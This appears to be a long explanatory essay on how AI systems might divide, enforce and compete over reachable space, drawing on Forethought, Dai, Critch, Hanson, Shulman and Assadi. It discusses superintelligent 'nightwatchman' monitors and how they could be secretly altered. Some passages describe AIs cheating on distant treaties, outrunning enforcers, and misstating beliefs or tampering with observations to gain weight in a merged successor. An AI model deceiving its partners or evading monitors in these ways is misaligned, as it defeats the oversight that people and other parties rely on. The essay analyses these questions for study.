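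The July 2026 critic of AI 2040 accepts for the sake of argument that human property survives, but objects to the permanent inequality that would follow. A person with 1,000 galaxies would have about 1,000 times as much usable energy as a person with one, and could use it to live about 1,000 times as long. Free sale would worsen this inequality. When Russia privatized its state companies, ordinary citizens received vouchers for shares, many sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. The critic would therefore ban the sale of space resources, as many countries ban the sale of organs.

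A ban on sales makes less sense among AIs of similar ability, because it would stop them from gaining by swapping near territory for far territory, and they would be much harder to cheat than a voucher holder. If their abilities differed greatly, a ban could protect the weaker AIs from selling for too little, although they might need the same protection during the original bargain. The critic's comparison of lifespans applies only to AIs that can use unlimited resources, since an AI that soon has enough for its purposes would lose little by owning a thousandth of what its rival owns.

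The critic also argues that people who expect a permanent division will take reckless risks to own more before it happens. AIs would have the same incentive if their shares depended on how powerful they were on the day of the deal. They could weaken this incentive by basing the shares on their power at an earlier date, such as each AI's computing power a year before the talks began. The AIs that had grown fastest since then would lose the most under this rule, so the others would have to offer them enough to accept it.

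## Enforcing a division across light-years

A division of the reachable universe helps only if the parties keep to it after their probes have left. Governments usually enforce agreements by detecting violations and responding with fines, sanctions or force. Sandberg concludes that the ability to do this disappears over large distances.

### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose one AI system seizes a galaxy that an agreement assigned to its rival, and the rival's nearest base is 2.5 million light-years away, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. The news takes 2.5 million years to reach the base, and a punitive fleet takes at least as long to arrive. The offender therefore has at least 5 million years, in which it could turn much of the galaxy into computation, weapons or more probes.

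Forethought doubts that anyone would send a fleet to enforce the division. A distant war would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences. If territory is much easier to hold than to take, that advantage also helps an offender that has had millions of years to fortify a stolen galaxy.

Voluntary exchanges have a similar weakness. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, because Andy in the Andromeda galaxy wants it to exist. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl would probably look the same as one running hedonium, so Earl might never learn that Andy had cheated. If he did, he would learn it some 2 million years late, after keeping his own side of the bargain all that time.

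Human history is a poor guide to keeping control over such distances. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, such as the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. In three months, a light signal covers about a seventeenth of the distance to the nearest star. It is unclear how quickly control weakens beyond that limit, and copies of one AI may need far less supervision than colonial governors did.

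Some offenders could avoid punishment by leaving. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider in *Outrunning the law* how fugitives and their pursuers, or powerful and weaker groups, would behave in deep space. They assume that settlers can expand their industry to make full use of any new resources, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Under these assumptions, expansion and escape are relatively easy for any reasonably large group. They expect competing groups either to flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or to expand massively and claim as many resources as possible.

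Distance gives a fleeing offender a long head start. Suppose an offender in Andromeda flees directly away from the Milky Way at a Lorentz factor (γ) of 10, and pursuers leave the Milky Way at γ = 100 as soon as they see it go. They would need about a billion years to catch it, even if space weren't expanding. If both sides travelled at the same maximum speed, the pursuers would never catch it.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that a group could prevent escapes through mass expansion. A fugitive would then have no unclaimed place to stop. But a system that wanted only to enforce the rules would have the same reason to hurry as one that wanted the resources, and its rivals might not be able to tell which it was.

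### When late punishment still deters

Late punishment can deter a system that cares enough about the distant future. Suppose a cheater gains g a year until punishment begins after τ years, and then loses ℓ a year for ever, compared with keeping the agreement. If it discounts the future at a rate ρ, a gain or loss t years from now is worth e^(−ρt) of its full value today. The gains are then worth g(1 − e^(−ρτ))/ρ in total, and the losses ℓe^(−ρτ)/ρ. Cheating doesn't pay if the losses are at least as large as the gains, which simplifies to

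e^(ρτ) ≤ 1 + ℓ/g.

The table gives the highest discount rate at which punishment still deters, assuming that the response travels at nearly the speed of light and ignoring the expansion of space.

| Distance to the punisher | Delay (τ) | Highest ρ per year if ℓ = g | Highest ρ per year if ℓ = 10g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light-years | 8.8 years | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
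| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 billion light-years | 2 billion years | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the yearly gain from cheating equals the yearly loss from punishment, a system with a discount rate of 1 per cent a year will cheat any partner more than about 35 light-years away. At a given distance, making the punishment ten times as severe raises the highest discount rate at which a system will keep the agreement by a factor of only about 3.5.

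Very patient AIs pass the test easily. As ρ approaches zero, e^(ρτ) approaches 1, so even a small permanent loss outweighs the gains of any fixed period. An AI that doesn't care when benefits occur would not accept a slightly worse outcome forever in exchange for 5 million years of gains.

Patient systems also have the strongest reason to seek distant galaxies, so many of the likely competitors should be easy to deter. But a system can be too impatient for deterrence to work and still want distant galaxies. At a discount rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, for example, a system fails the test for a partner in Andromeda but still values a galaxy it will reach in 2.5 million years at 61 per cent of its full worth.

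### What could still undo the deal

The formula assumes that punishment is certain. If it comes only with probability q, and a cheater that escapes it keeps gaining for ever, the condition becomes

e^(ρτ) ≤ q(1 + ℓ/g).

If a system would gain as much from unpunished cheating as it would lose from being punished, it should cheat whenever its chance of punishment is below one half, even if it is perfectly patient. Patience therefore doesn't prevent cheating when the victim is unlikely to notice the violation, identify the offender and think a war worthwhile.

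Dangers unrelated to cheating have the same effect as impatience. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing everything it owns, it should discount later losses by about one part in a million a year. That is seven times the highest rate at which an equal punishment from Andromeda would deter it.

A cheating colony with no other holdings could also seize a galaxy and quickly turn it into whatever the colony values most. A fleet that arrived millions of years later to punish the colony could take almost nothing from it. The colony could instead use the stolen galaxy to build a force that defeats the fleet.

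Punishment may also become impossible after a certain date, when the expansion of space would put a cheater out of its victim's reach by the time news of the offence arrived. Neither side could then seize the other's territory, so the date matters mainly for promises about what each side does within its own territory, such as a ban on simulating torture. If both sides expect these promises to lapse, the threat to stop cooperating may no longer deter cheating long before that date.

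Rivals could avoid most of these problems by placing an enforcer at every star in advance. If an enforcer could respond within a year, an equal punishment would deter even a system that discounts the future at 69 per cent a year. An enforcer that controlled the launch site could prevent the offence.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposed such an enforcer in August 2026. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", which would enforce a short list of common rules wherever the probe settled. The rules would forbid seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people from attack. The proposal develops a passing suggestion in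 the AI 2040 supplement, and Forethought acknowledges that others had similar ideas earlier.

To do this job, the nightwatchman would have to remain more powerful than everyone else in its colony. It would monitor the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, and audit how colonists used computers and other resources. Any new superintelligent AI would have to share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. Forethought hopes the nightwatchman could concentrate on large industrial sites and leave individuals alone. Monitoring could be fairly lax for minor rules, such as a tax for public goods, but would have to be extremely strict for anything that might trigger vacuum decay.

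The nightwatchman would spread with the settlers, because it would stop any probe from leaving a colony without a copy of it on board. It would also block launches that broke agreed limits on racing, so Hanson's "sooners", settlers who stay ahead of everyone else's police, could never set out. Colonists could ask it to enforce private contracts between stars. In the earlier example, Andy's local nightwatchman could check that he was running copies of Earl and make him keep running them for as long as he had promised.

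Forethought wants a nightwatchman in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or cause a galactic-scale catastrophe. It would exempt very slow probes and those that can't copy themselves, but nobody yet knows how advanced a probe would have to be to do either. If the nightwatchman is sent too late, existing colonies might be able to outrun or overpower it.

The rules could change after launch if a legitimate vote added a prohibition or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Every nightwatchman would adopt the change, but light delay would make this slow and uneven. An update from the solar system would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and 20,000 years to catch a probe that had left a year earlier at γ = 100. Eventually, the most distant settlements would stop receiving messages. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers, since scientists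 would probably have identified the main ones before anyone left the solar system.

The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had claimed every reachable star and, ideally, the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, so that a disaster in one could not spread to the others. Forethought suggests that the vast majority of people might live after that, so only a small fraction would ever live under surveillance. But the owners of each galaxy would then be free to create suffering, and rivals in the same cluster could restart old disputes because they would still be within reach of each other.

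### Lock-in, shared bugs and surveillance

Forethought worries that this system could make bad rules permanent. A code that was too broad and too hard to change could stop moral and social progress. If it was too narrow, rogue actors would find loopholes, and if it was too easy to change, they could rewrite it. Forethought would therefore delay expansion until people had reflected carefully on the rules. It thinks the plan involves close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions include devoting the whole universe to a single purpose and putting a very wise AI in charge of every important decision.

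The nightwatchmen would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought hopes for far fewer than one expected failure across all civilizations and the whole future. With 10²² stars in reach, each star's chance of ever having a failure would have to be far below one in 10²². If eight independent systems each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all eight failing would be one in 10²⁴. But a bug they all shared could disable all eight at once.

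Using several designs would limit the damage from any one bug but make it more likely that a bug existed somewhere. If each design had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, a single design used everywhere would have a 1 per cent chance of failing everywhere. With 100 designs, each guarding a hundredth of the stars, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 63 per cent. Using 100 designs would be safer if the threat were theft or cruelty, because a single flaw would expose only a hundredth of the stars. It would be more dangerous if the threat were vacuum decay, which could spread from one failure to everyone in reach.

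Placing different designs at the same star could reduce both risks. If three designs guarded every star and acted by majority vote, at least two would have to be flawed for the system to fail, and the probability of that is about 0.03 per cent. The designs would also need a safe way to overrule a faulty one that resisted.

Some people would object to such extensive surveillance even if it worked perfectly. Forethought accepts that the surveillance conflicts with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy, and that the future might be worth less to people who hold them. It wouldn't trust any current government with this power, since tools for stopping terrorists can also detect political dissidents. But it expects developers will probably be able to build AI systems that provably stay within a narrow role. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees of this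 kind.

### Building one with a rival

Rivals would also have reason to be cautious about a nightwatchman strong enough to control every colony, because whoever had secretly altered it could use it to take them all. The potential gain would be far larger than from cheating on an ordinary treaty, which might win a few galaxies.

The nightwatchman may be easier to verify because it would be a new system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argues that checking an AI during construction seems much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. Two rivals could agree on a specification, build the nightwatchman at a shared site and inspect each part. They could also require a formal proof that the program meets the specification. Checking such a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so a weaker system could verify a proof it couldn't have found itself.

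Even with a correct proof, the stronger rival might cheat by hiding a flaw in the hardware or exploiting a loophole in the specification that the weaker one had missed. As a safeguard, each side could put its own inspector on every probe, and the resulting colony could launch new probes only if both inspectors agreed. Neither rival could then expand secretly, but either could block all further expansion and demand concessions for lifting its veto.

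They would also have to watch for secret launches from the rest of the solar system. Launching one kilogram at γ = 2 takes as much energy as a 21-megatonne bomb releases, which would be hard to hide. Slow probes would be much harder to detect. At a tenth of the speed of light, a 30-gram replicator would need a launch mass of only about 220 grams, including the fuel to brake with a fusion rocket whose exhaust travelled at 5 per cent of light speed. A perfectly efficient launcher could gather the energy in a year by collecting an average of about 3 megawatts, roughly what one large wind turbine produces at full power.

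A probe travelling at 10 per cent of light speed would need 44 years to reach a star 4.4 light-years away. A joint probe carrying a nightwatchman at 80 per cent of light speed could leave up to 38 years later and still arrive first. The rivals could therefore tolerate some gaps in their inspections if they settled the nearest stars together soon after reaching agreement.

### A common successor

Rivals able to build a trustworthy AI together might not need separate territories. Dai compares them with two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading partners must bargain, enforce contracts and work with incomplete information about each other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners must then keep staff from putting their own interests ahead of the company's. Two AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI to pursue a weighted mix of their goals and giving it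 all their information and assets. They would need to verify the new AI only once, during construction.

If U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each founder's goals, the successor would maximize

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is the weight on the first founder's goals. All its copies would share this aim, so they would have no internal borders to guard and no division of territory to enforce.

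Dai suggests that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained. Minds that couldn't merge might rewrite their own goals to match, but they would need some way to check each other, such as a trusted third party. He points out that there would be no third party once only two groups were left. Building a successor together might avoid this problem, although one side would still have to hand over its assets first. Each side could hand over 1 per cent at a time, so that neither could lose much if the other stopped.

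The plan also assumes that the founders can express their goals as utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome, but systems built from neural networks might have no separate part that contains their goals. Dai doubts that intelligence consists only of optimization, but suggests that an AI might be able to treat its remaining goals as an optimization problem once it had answered its philosophical questions.

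Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described cases in which rational AIs would refuse such a merger. Suppose one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples, and neither values a smaller share. A successor that gave both goals equal weight would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed. If paperclips had a 90 per cent chance and staples 89 per cent, it would always choose paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge.

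Founders with simpler goals would face the same problem. If each valued galaxies in proportion to their number, a successor that gave the first founder's goals a weight of w = 0.51 would devote every galaxy to them. If value instead grew with the square root of the number of galaxies, the same weight would give those goals 52 per cent of the galaxies.

A lottery could make a merger acceptable in both cases. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) allows the jointly owned machine to choose between policies at random before it receives any information, and then keep to its choice. With even odds, the paperclip and staple AIs would each have about a 45 per cent chance of success. The successor would have to draw the lottery after receiving their assets, because otherwise the loser would back out. Critch also suggests slightly adjusting the founders' utility functions so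 that the successor can aim for a particular compromise.

### Why the agreed weights may need protection

A successor also has to decide what to do when its founders disagree about facts. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Its contents are worth 3 units to each of them, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2 units. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Each would try its own guess if it acted separately, expecting 2.7 units. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. It would expect 1.35 units from trying one, less than the dollar is worth, and would leave the safe closed. The AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

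Critch works out what a successor should do instead. He considers policies that are Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy would be better for one founder without being worse for the other, with each founder judging by its own beliefs. To follow such a policy, the successor must use each founder's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that founder's goals. It must also give more weight to the founder whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If the starting weights are w₁ and w₂, their ratio after a set of observations o becomes

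(w₁/w₂) × P₁(o)/P₂(o),

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the founders gave those observations, given the successor's actions.

Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Half the cake is worth 20 points to each of them, and the whole cake 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. An even split gives each of them 20 points. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 27 points. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can do this well for both. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents the result as a generalization of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which covers fixed weights for parties with the same beliefs.

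Founders that begin as equals might therefore not stay equal. Suppose two AIs disagree about how much dangerous dust lies between the galaxies, and one had given a 90 per cent probability to what their successor finds while the other had given it 10 per cent. The weights on their goals would shift from 1:1 to 9:1. After three such independent observations in total, all favouring the same founder, the weights would be 729:1. Both founders would have accepted this rule in advance because each expected to gain from it, but one founder's goals would count for almost nothing from then on.

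This gives the founders several reasons to interfere. Critch warns that they might exaggerate what they could obtain without a deal, or misstate their beliefs to make the successor's decisions seem more important to them. They might also tamper with the observations that shift the weights. A founder that had kept some assets could try to withdraw once its weight fell. A minimum weight for each side would reduce these temptations but would also rule out some bets that both sides wanted to make.

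Critch's result applies to a single machine with one stream of observations, but copies of a successor in different galaxies would observe different things. The weights might shift to 9 to 1 in favour of one founder in one galaxy and 9 to 1 in favour of the other in the next. The copies could still cooperate if they treated these local weights as parts of a single plan, but they would become rivals if they adopted them as permanent goals. The founders could prevent this by settling as many factual disagreements as possible before launch and then fixing the same weights in every copy, though they would give up the gains from any later bets.

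## Which goals survive long competition

Two AIs that build a common successor can fix its goals in every copy, but they can't control the goals of others who might reach the frontier. If settlers with other goals expand slightly faster, they could take most of the territory, however well the successor preserves its own goals. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson argues that this kind of competition could decide what our distant descendants are like, regardless of what anyone would have chosen for them.

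### When coordination comes too late

The essay describes the edge of a settled region a million years from now. Hanson assumes that technology has long since stopped improving and that nearly everyone has the same technology. He also assumes that settlers must stop often on long journeys and that a settled star takes far fewer resources to defend than to capture. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants, and offers the analysis as a baseline for comparing other futures.

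The outcome depends on the period that begins when rival groups can first settle other stars. While the economy around Earth is growing quickly, later expeditions will be richer and better equipped, so they can overrun anyone who defects. They lose this advantage as growth slows, and settlers who are far enough ahead can also dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably. If enough settlers with different aims have left by then, nobody at home can control the frontier with threats or rewards.

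A civilization that coordinated in time could still choose how it expands. Hanson imagines a stable central government that spends a million years making sure all colonists have nearly the same character, with each colonist policing its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self. If these colonists all wanted to expand slowly, the civilization would expand slowly.

Without such a government, Hanson expects life at the frontier to be as hard as it is for most wild animals. A colony that used its energy to build giant sculptures or calculate the digits of pi would fall behind one that used all of it for growth and speed. He adds that the settlers could still find value and happiness in their lives.

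Competition has much less influence on who lives behind the frontier. A colony can use a tiny fraction of its resources to leave a few settlers at its star for good. These settlers can then develop the star, repel later arrivals and fill the empty stars nearby. The race selects against leaving anyone behind, but so weakly that Hanson thinks the goals of those who stay could be fairly arbitrary.

Suppose one lineage owns 90 per cent of the colonies at the frontier and leaves settlers at one star in 100, while another owns 10 per cent and leaves settlers at one star in ten. The second lineage would found about 53 per cent of the lasting colonies. Since nearly all stars end up behind the frontier, the goals of the lineage that wins the race might govern only a minority of stars.

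### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, argued in 2012 that settlers with better goals could also keep up at the frontier. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start using resources for what they value.

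This strategy requires each Eudaimonian probe to carry instructions for what to do later. The instructions could state the final goal in full or simply tell the colony to obey orders that arrive later. Shulman estimates that any probe would need perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data for navigation and construction, and that the instructions might add one part in a billion to this. Since engines, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data, he suggests that the instructions might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years.

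This guess fits the figures in *Eternity in six hours*. At the storage density of DNA, 100 exabytes would weigh about 0.8 grams. Adding a billionth of that mass to a 30-gram probe, with the same launch energy, would slow it by about 4 parts per trillion at γ = 2 and 0.25 parts per trillion at γ = 10.

In a race without any luck, falling even a hundredth of a light-year behind matters, because it makes the Eudaimonians about four days late at every galaxy 10 billion light-years away. Shulman replies that meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would cause much larger random differences. The Eudaimonians could also cancel the delay by launching with about three parts in 100 billion more energy. Real rivals would almost certainly differ in resources by far more than that, so their starting resources would matter more than their goals.

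The argument depends on a limit to how far any civilization can travel. If unclaimed galaxies went on forever, any speed disadvantage, however small, would eventually be too large. After a trillion trillion light-years, a civilization slowed by one part in a trillion would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster one would have surrounded it. The expansion of space ends the race long before this can happen.

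Shulman also expects the two civilizations to behave differently once they fall behind the frontier. Locusts would keep burning resources for the slightest chance of helping, for example by dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations could guide the settlers in front. The Eudaimonians would stop when the expected gain in territory was worth less than the resources used. Shulman reckons that dividing the universe evenly without waste could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it.

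Hanson largely agreed, provided that the Eudaimonians started with a large share of the frontier and waited to use each star until it could no longer help them in the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter said that owners might never be able to relax if stars were hard to defend. Shulman accepted that this could spoil plans lasting trillions of years, but thought the owners could at least use their resources quickly.

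### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's argument is a special case of strategy-stealing, the claim that an actor can preserve its share by copying its rivals' growth. Dai disputes this claim. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a sure way to win a game in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

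In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies a looser version of this idea to AI. He supposes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would win them similar "flexible influence", or power they can later use for any purpose. He intended this as an assumption to use in other arguments, such as an argument that a particular way of building AI would turn out acceptably.

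Copying works best in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dai objects that a race in which both sides can burn resources isn't zero-sum. Copying may then preserve an actor's share while the total shrinks, and the two sides' goals affect how much each is willing to burn.

Dai's galaxy contest illustrates this if one player is a Eudaimonian and the other a Locust. The Locust places no value on what it keeps at home, so it burns its whole half of the first galaxy. The Eudaimonian does best by burning only 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the second. If a new galaxy comes within reach in each round and the Locust always burns everything it has won, the Eudaimonian does best by burning less each round. The Locust takes 71 per cent of the first new galaxy, 84 per cent of the next and 92 per cent of the one after that.

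The Eudaimonian would end up with about 0.62 of a galaxy, however many rounds they played. If it copied the Locust instead, it would keep its place at the frontier and win half of every new galaxy, but it would burn that half in the next round, so it would never hold more than 0.5 of a galaxy.

In a single round for 100 galaxies, both sides would burn everything they had anyway, so the Eudaimonian would lose nothing extra by copying. Shulman's conclusion is therefore strong for a few very long flights, but weak for many flights of similar length if settlers can quickly burn whole galaxies.

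Some goals require resources early. A system that wants to help people who are alive now can't invest everything in growth. Christiano thinks this may give longer-term planners a one-time advantage without changing how the contest works afterwards. If two systems start with equal resources and one immediately uses a fifth of its own, its share of the total falls to 44 per cent and stays there as long as both grow at the same rate.

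Dai replies that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value. The loss also compounds if the early use continues. If one system grew by 3.5 per cent a year and the other used a tenth of its growth for other purposes, the second system's share would fall from half to about 12 per cent by the time the first had grown a billionfold.

An actor also has to understand a strategy before it can copy it. Dai doubts that humans could follow an AI's more complicated plans, and thinks that an AI that respected its user's mistakes would fall behind one that didn't. Two AIs of similar ability would have less trouble understanding each other's strategies. But a goal can also make its holder easier to threaten. For example, a cautious system might concede territory to a reckless one, and it can't copy the reckless system's threat because nobody believes it would carry it out.

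### What selection needs

In Hanson's argument, selection shapes the frontier only if settlers vary enough in character, pass their character on to their descendants and go through enough generations. He thinks one or two colonists willing to sacrifice anything to win would provide enough variation at first, given enough generations of competition.

The number of generations needed depends on how much a goal slows its holder down. Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers of colonies, but each generation of one lineage founds a fraction s fewer colonies than the other. After n generations, the ratio between their numbers is

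(1 − s)ⁿ, or about e^(−sn).

The table gives the handicapped lineage's final share of all colonies in the newest generation. The three columns are for direct launches to every galaxy, a series of 20-light-year flights across the Milky Way, and a series of flights of the same length to the edge of the reachable universe.

| Handicap per generation (s) | 3 generations | 5,000 generations | 770 million generations |
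|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49.2% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 1 in a million | 50.0% | 49.9% | Almost nothing |
| 1 in a trillion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.98% |

If Shulman is right that better goals impose a handicap of about one in a trillion, selection has almost no effect on them over the longest series of short flights. A handicap of one in a million would eliminate them over the same series, but would matter little with direct launches. Selection could still favour other traits, such as launching at the right moment, because these affect growth much more than a few extra instructions do.

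A faster lineage that appears after the race has begun also needs time to spread. Suppose it starts at one point on a flat frontier and expands at (1 + δ) times the frontier's speed. By the time the frontier has advanced a distance D, the newcomers hold a circular patch of it with a radius of

D√(2δ + δ²).

If the frontier advances 10 billion light-years, and we ignore the expansion of space, newcomers who are 1 per cent faster win a patch with a radius of 1.4 billion light-years. Newcomers who are faster by one part in a trillion win a patch with a radius of only 14,000 light-years, less than that of the Milky Way. The speed of light also limits how much faster anyone can be. If the frontier already advances at γ = 10, newcomers can be at most 0.5 per cent faster, which limits their patch to a radius of about a billion light-years.

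### Can AIs keep the same goals?

AIs could prevent nearly all accidental changes in stored data. Suppose a colony keeps 21 copies of its goals and corrects them by majority vote once a year, and each bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any copy between checks. If colonies at 10²² stars each stored a gigabyte of goals this way for 10 billion years, the expected total number of uncorrected errors would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Ordinary copying errors would therefore produce no variation for selection to act on. The calculation doesn't cover a design flaw or an attack that alters most of the copies at once.

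Preserving data is enough to preserve an AI's goals only if they are separate from the rest of its thinking. In a neural network, learning something new might also change the goals. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how institutions run by AI could deal with this. In the method, as summarized in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the founders train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its working successors still have the same aims. Forethought compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to judges born centuries later.

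The original AI would have to judge successors that know far more than it does. A critic of the lock-in argument imagines a civilization whose AIs all share an unnoticed flaw in their reasoning. Someone could exploit the flaw by arguing persuasively for a new design that secretly has different aims, and the original AI might approve it because it shares the flaw. The civilization could ban all reasoning that might change its values, but this would halt progress in philosophy, and it is unclear how a filter could recognize every dangerous argument.

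Goals could also change in ways their owners accept. *AGI and Lock-in* counts a feature of the future as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out, even if it keeps changing. An AI that followed a fixed method for revising its values could therefore be locked in without having fixed values. If copies in different galaxies used the same method but learned different things, they might end up with different values and become rivals.

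Forethought expects people and AIs to gain other ways of making their values last. They could design successors that share their preferences, live indefinitely, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could change certain beliefs. In the past, death and generational turnover have kept values from lasting this way. Forethought isn't certain that any of these changes will happen, but expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be.

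Hanson doubts that values can be locked in so easily. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he criticizes the philosopher William MacAskill's case for lock-in, which he thinks requires one power with stable values to impose its will everywhere for ever. He thinks this could even remotely happen only if a single AI improved itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, and he is sceptical of that. But lock-in doesn't require a single ruler if several owners can each keep a share. Forethought argues that a country could lock in its own institutions and keep its share of power, or rivals could sign a treaty that AIs enforce indefinitely.

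Forethought warns that some distant settlements will inevitably go rogue, but this depends on their goals drifting. Drift is plausible for settlements of people or of AIs that keep learning freely. AIs that check themselves against a stored original would drift only if the checks failed, and nobody can yet estimate how likely that is.

A few rogue settlements wouldn't necessarily change which goals prevail. If one star system in a trillion went rogue and stayed where it was, nearly everything would still belong to owners with the original goals. A rogue system that appeared behind the frontier would be surrounded by occupied stars, and strong defences could contain it unless it could trigger vacuum decay.

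### When competition stops deciding

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition leads the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which most of humanity took up without anyone deciding that it should. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they usually won when the two groups fought over it.

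Rapid technological change may make competition look weaker than it is. Assadi argues that selection today has little time to favour the institutions best suited to one level of technology before the next arrives. If progress eventually stops, as Hanson assumes, selection will have much longer to work. Competition could also change what people or AIs value, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose one their ancestors wouldn't have wanted.

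He identifies three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between independent actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is bound to win when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is the probability that there is no world government, p₂ is the probability of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and p₃ is the probability of no strong defensive advantage if both of the others are missing. Someone who gives each a probability of 50 per cent should see at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get the bound below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, each would have to be under 22 per cent. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

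The assumption that competition is bound to win may be too strong for a race with direct launches, since selection would have only a few generations to act. But without a defensive advantage, neighbours could keep competing after settling every star, by building weapons or attacking each other.

A world government could ban practices that win contests but that nobody wants. It would have to include settlements in space, and it would have to last, because one that collapsed into rival states after a million years would have governed for only a tiny part of the time available.

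Independent actors can sometimes achieve the same result without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They also monitored the system themselves, which is much harder for settlers who learn of a violation millions of years late.

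Assadi hopes AIs may be better than people at making binding agreements, but doesn't find the case for near-perfect cooperation convincing. He cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear disarmament verification software that looked legitimate but let one side cheat. The winning program could count an object with very little fissile material as a genuine weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Rivals who jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty would have to rule out the same kind of trick.

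When defense is much easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors without losing its territory, so it doesn't need an agreement with them. The sea once protected the Andaman Islanders from the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are very easy to defend, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. Some might later trade or give away stars, but the original division would still strongly influence the final one. The surviving goals would then largely be those of whoever claimed the most territory at the start.

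Defence alone doesn't protect goals that require early spending, since their holders may claim little territory to defend. Assadi notes that people might have to give up benefits now for the sake of the far future, and that it is uncertain whether they would. Patient AIs could do this more easily, which is why Shulman's Eudaimonians can keep up with the Locusts.

Finnveden points out that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Assadi considers this issue important but leaves it out to limit the scope of his paper. A government or treaty binds only its members, so a civilization that had ended all competition at home could still face others who had never agreed to its rules. Hanson makes a similar point against permanent lock-in, since he expects even a power that dominated Earth's civilization to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

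A strong defensive advantage would still protect a civilization when it met another, but only within the territory it had already claimed. If two civilizations start expanding at the same time and nothing is in their way, one that expands 10 per cent more slowly will have claimed about 27 per cent less space by any given date. Even a civilization without internal rivals would therefore have some reason to hurry if it expected to meet others.
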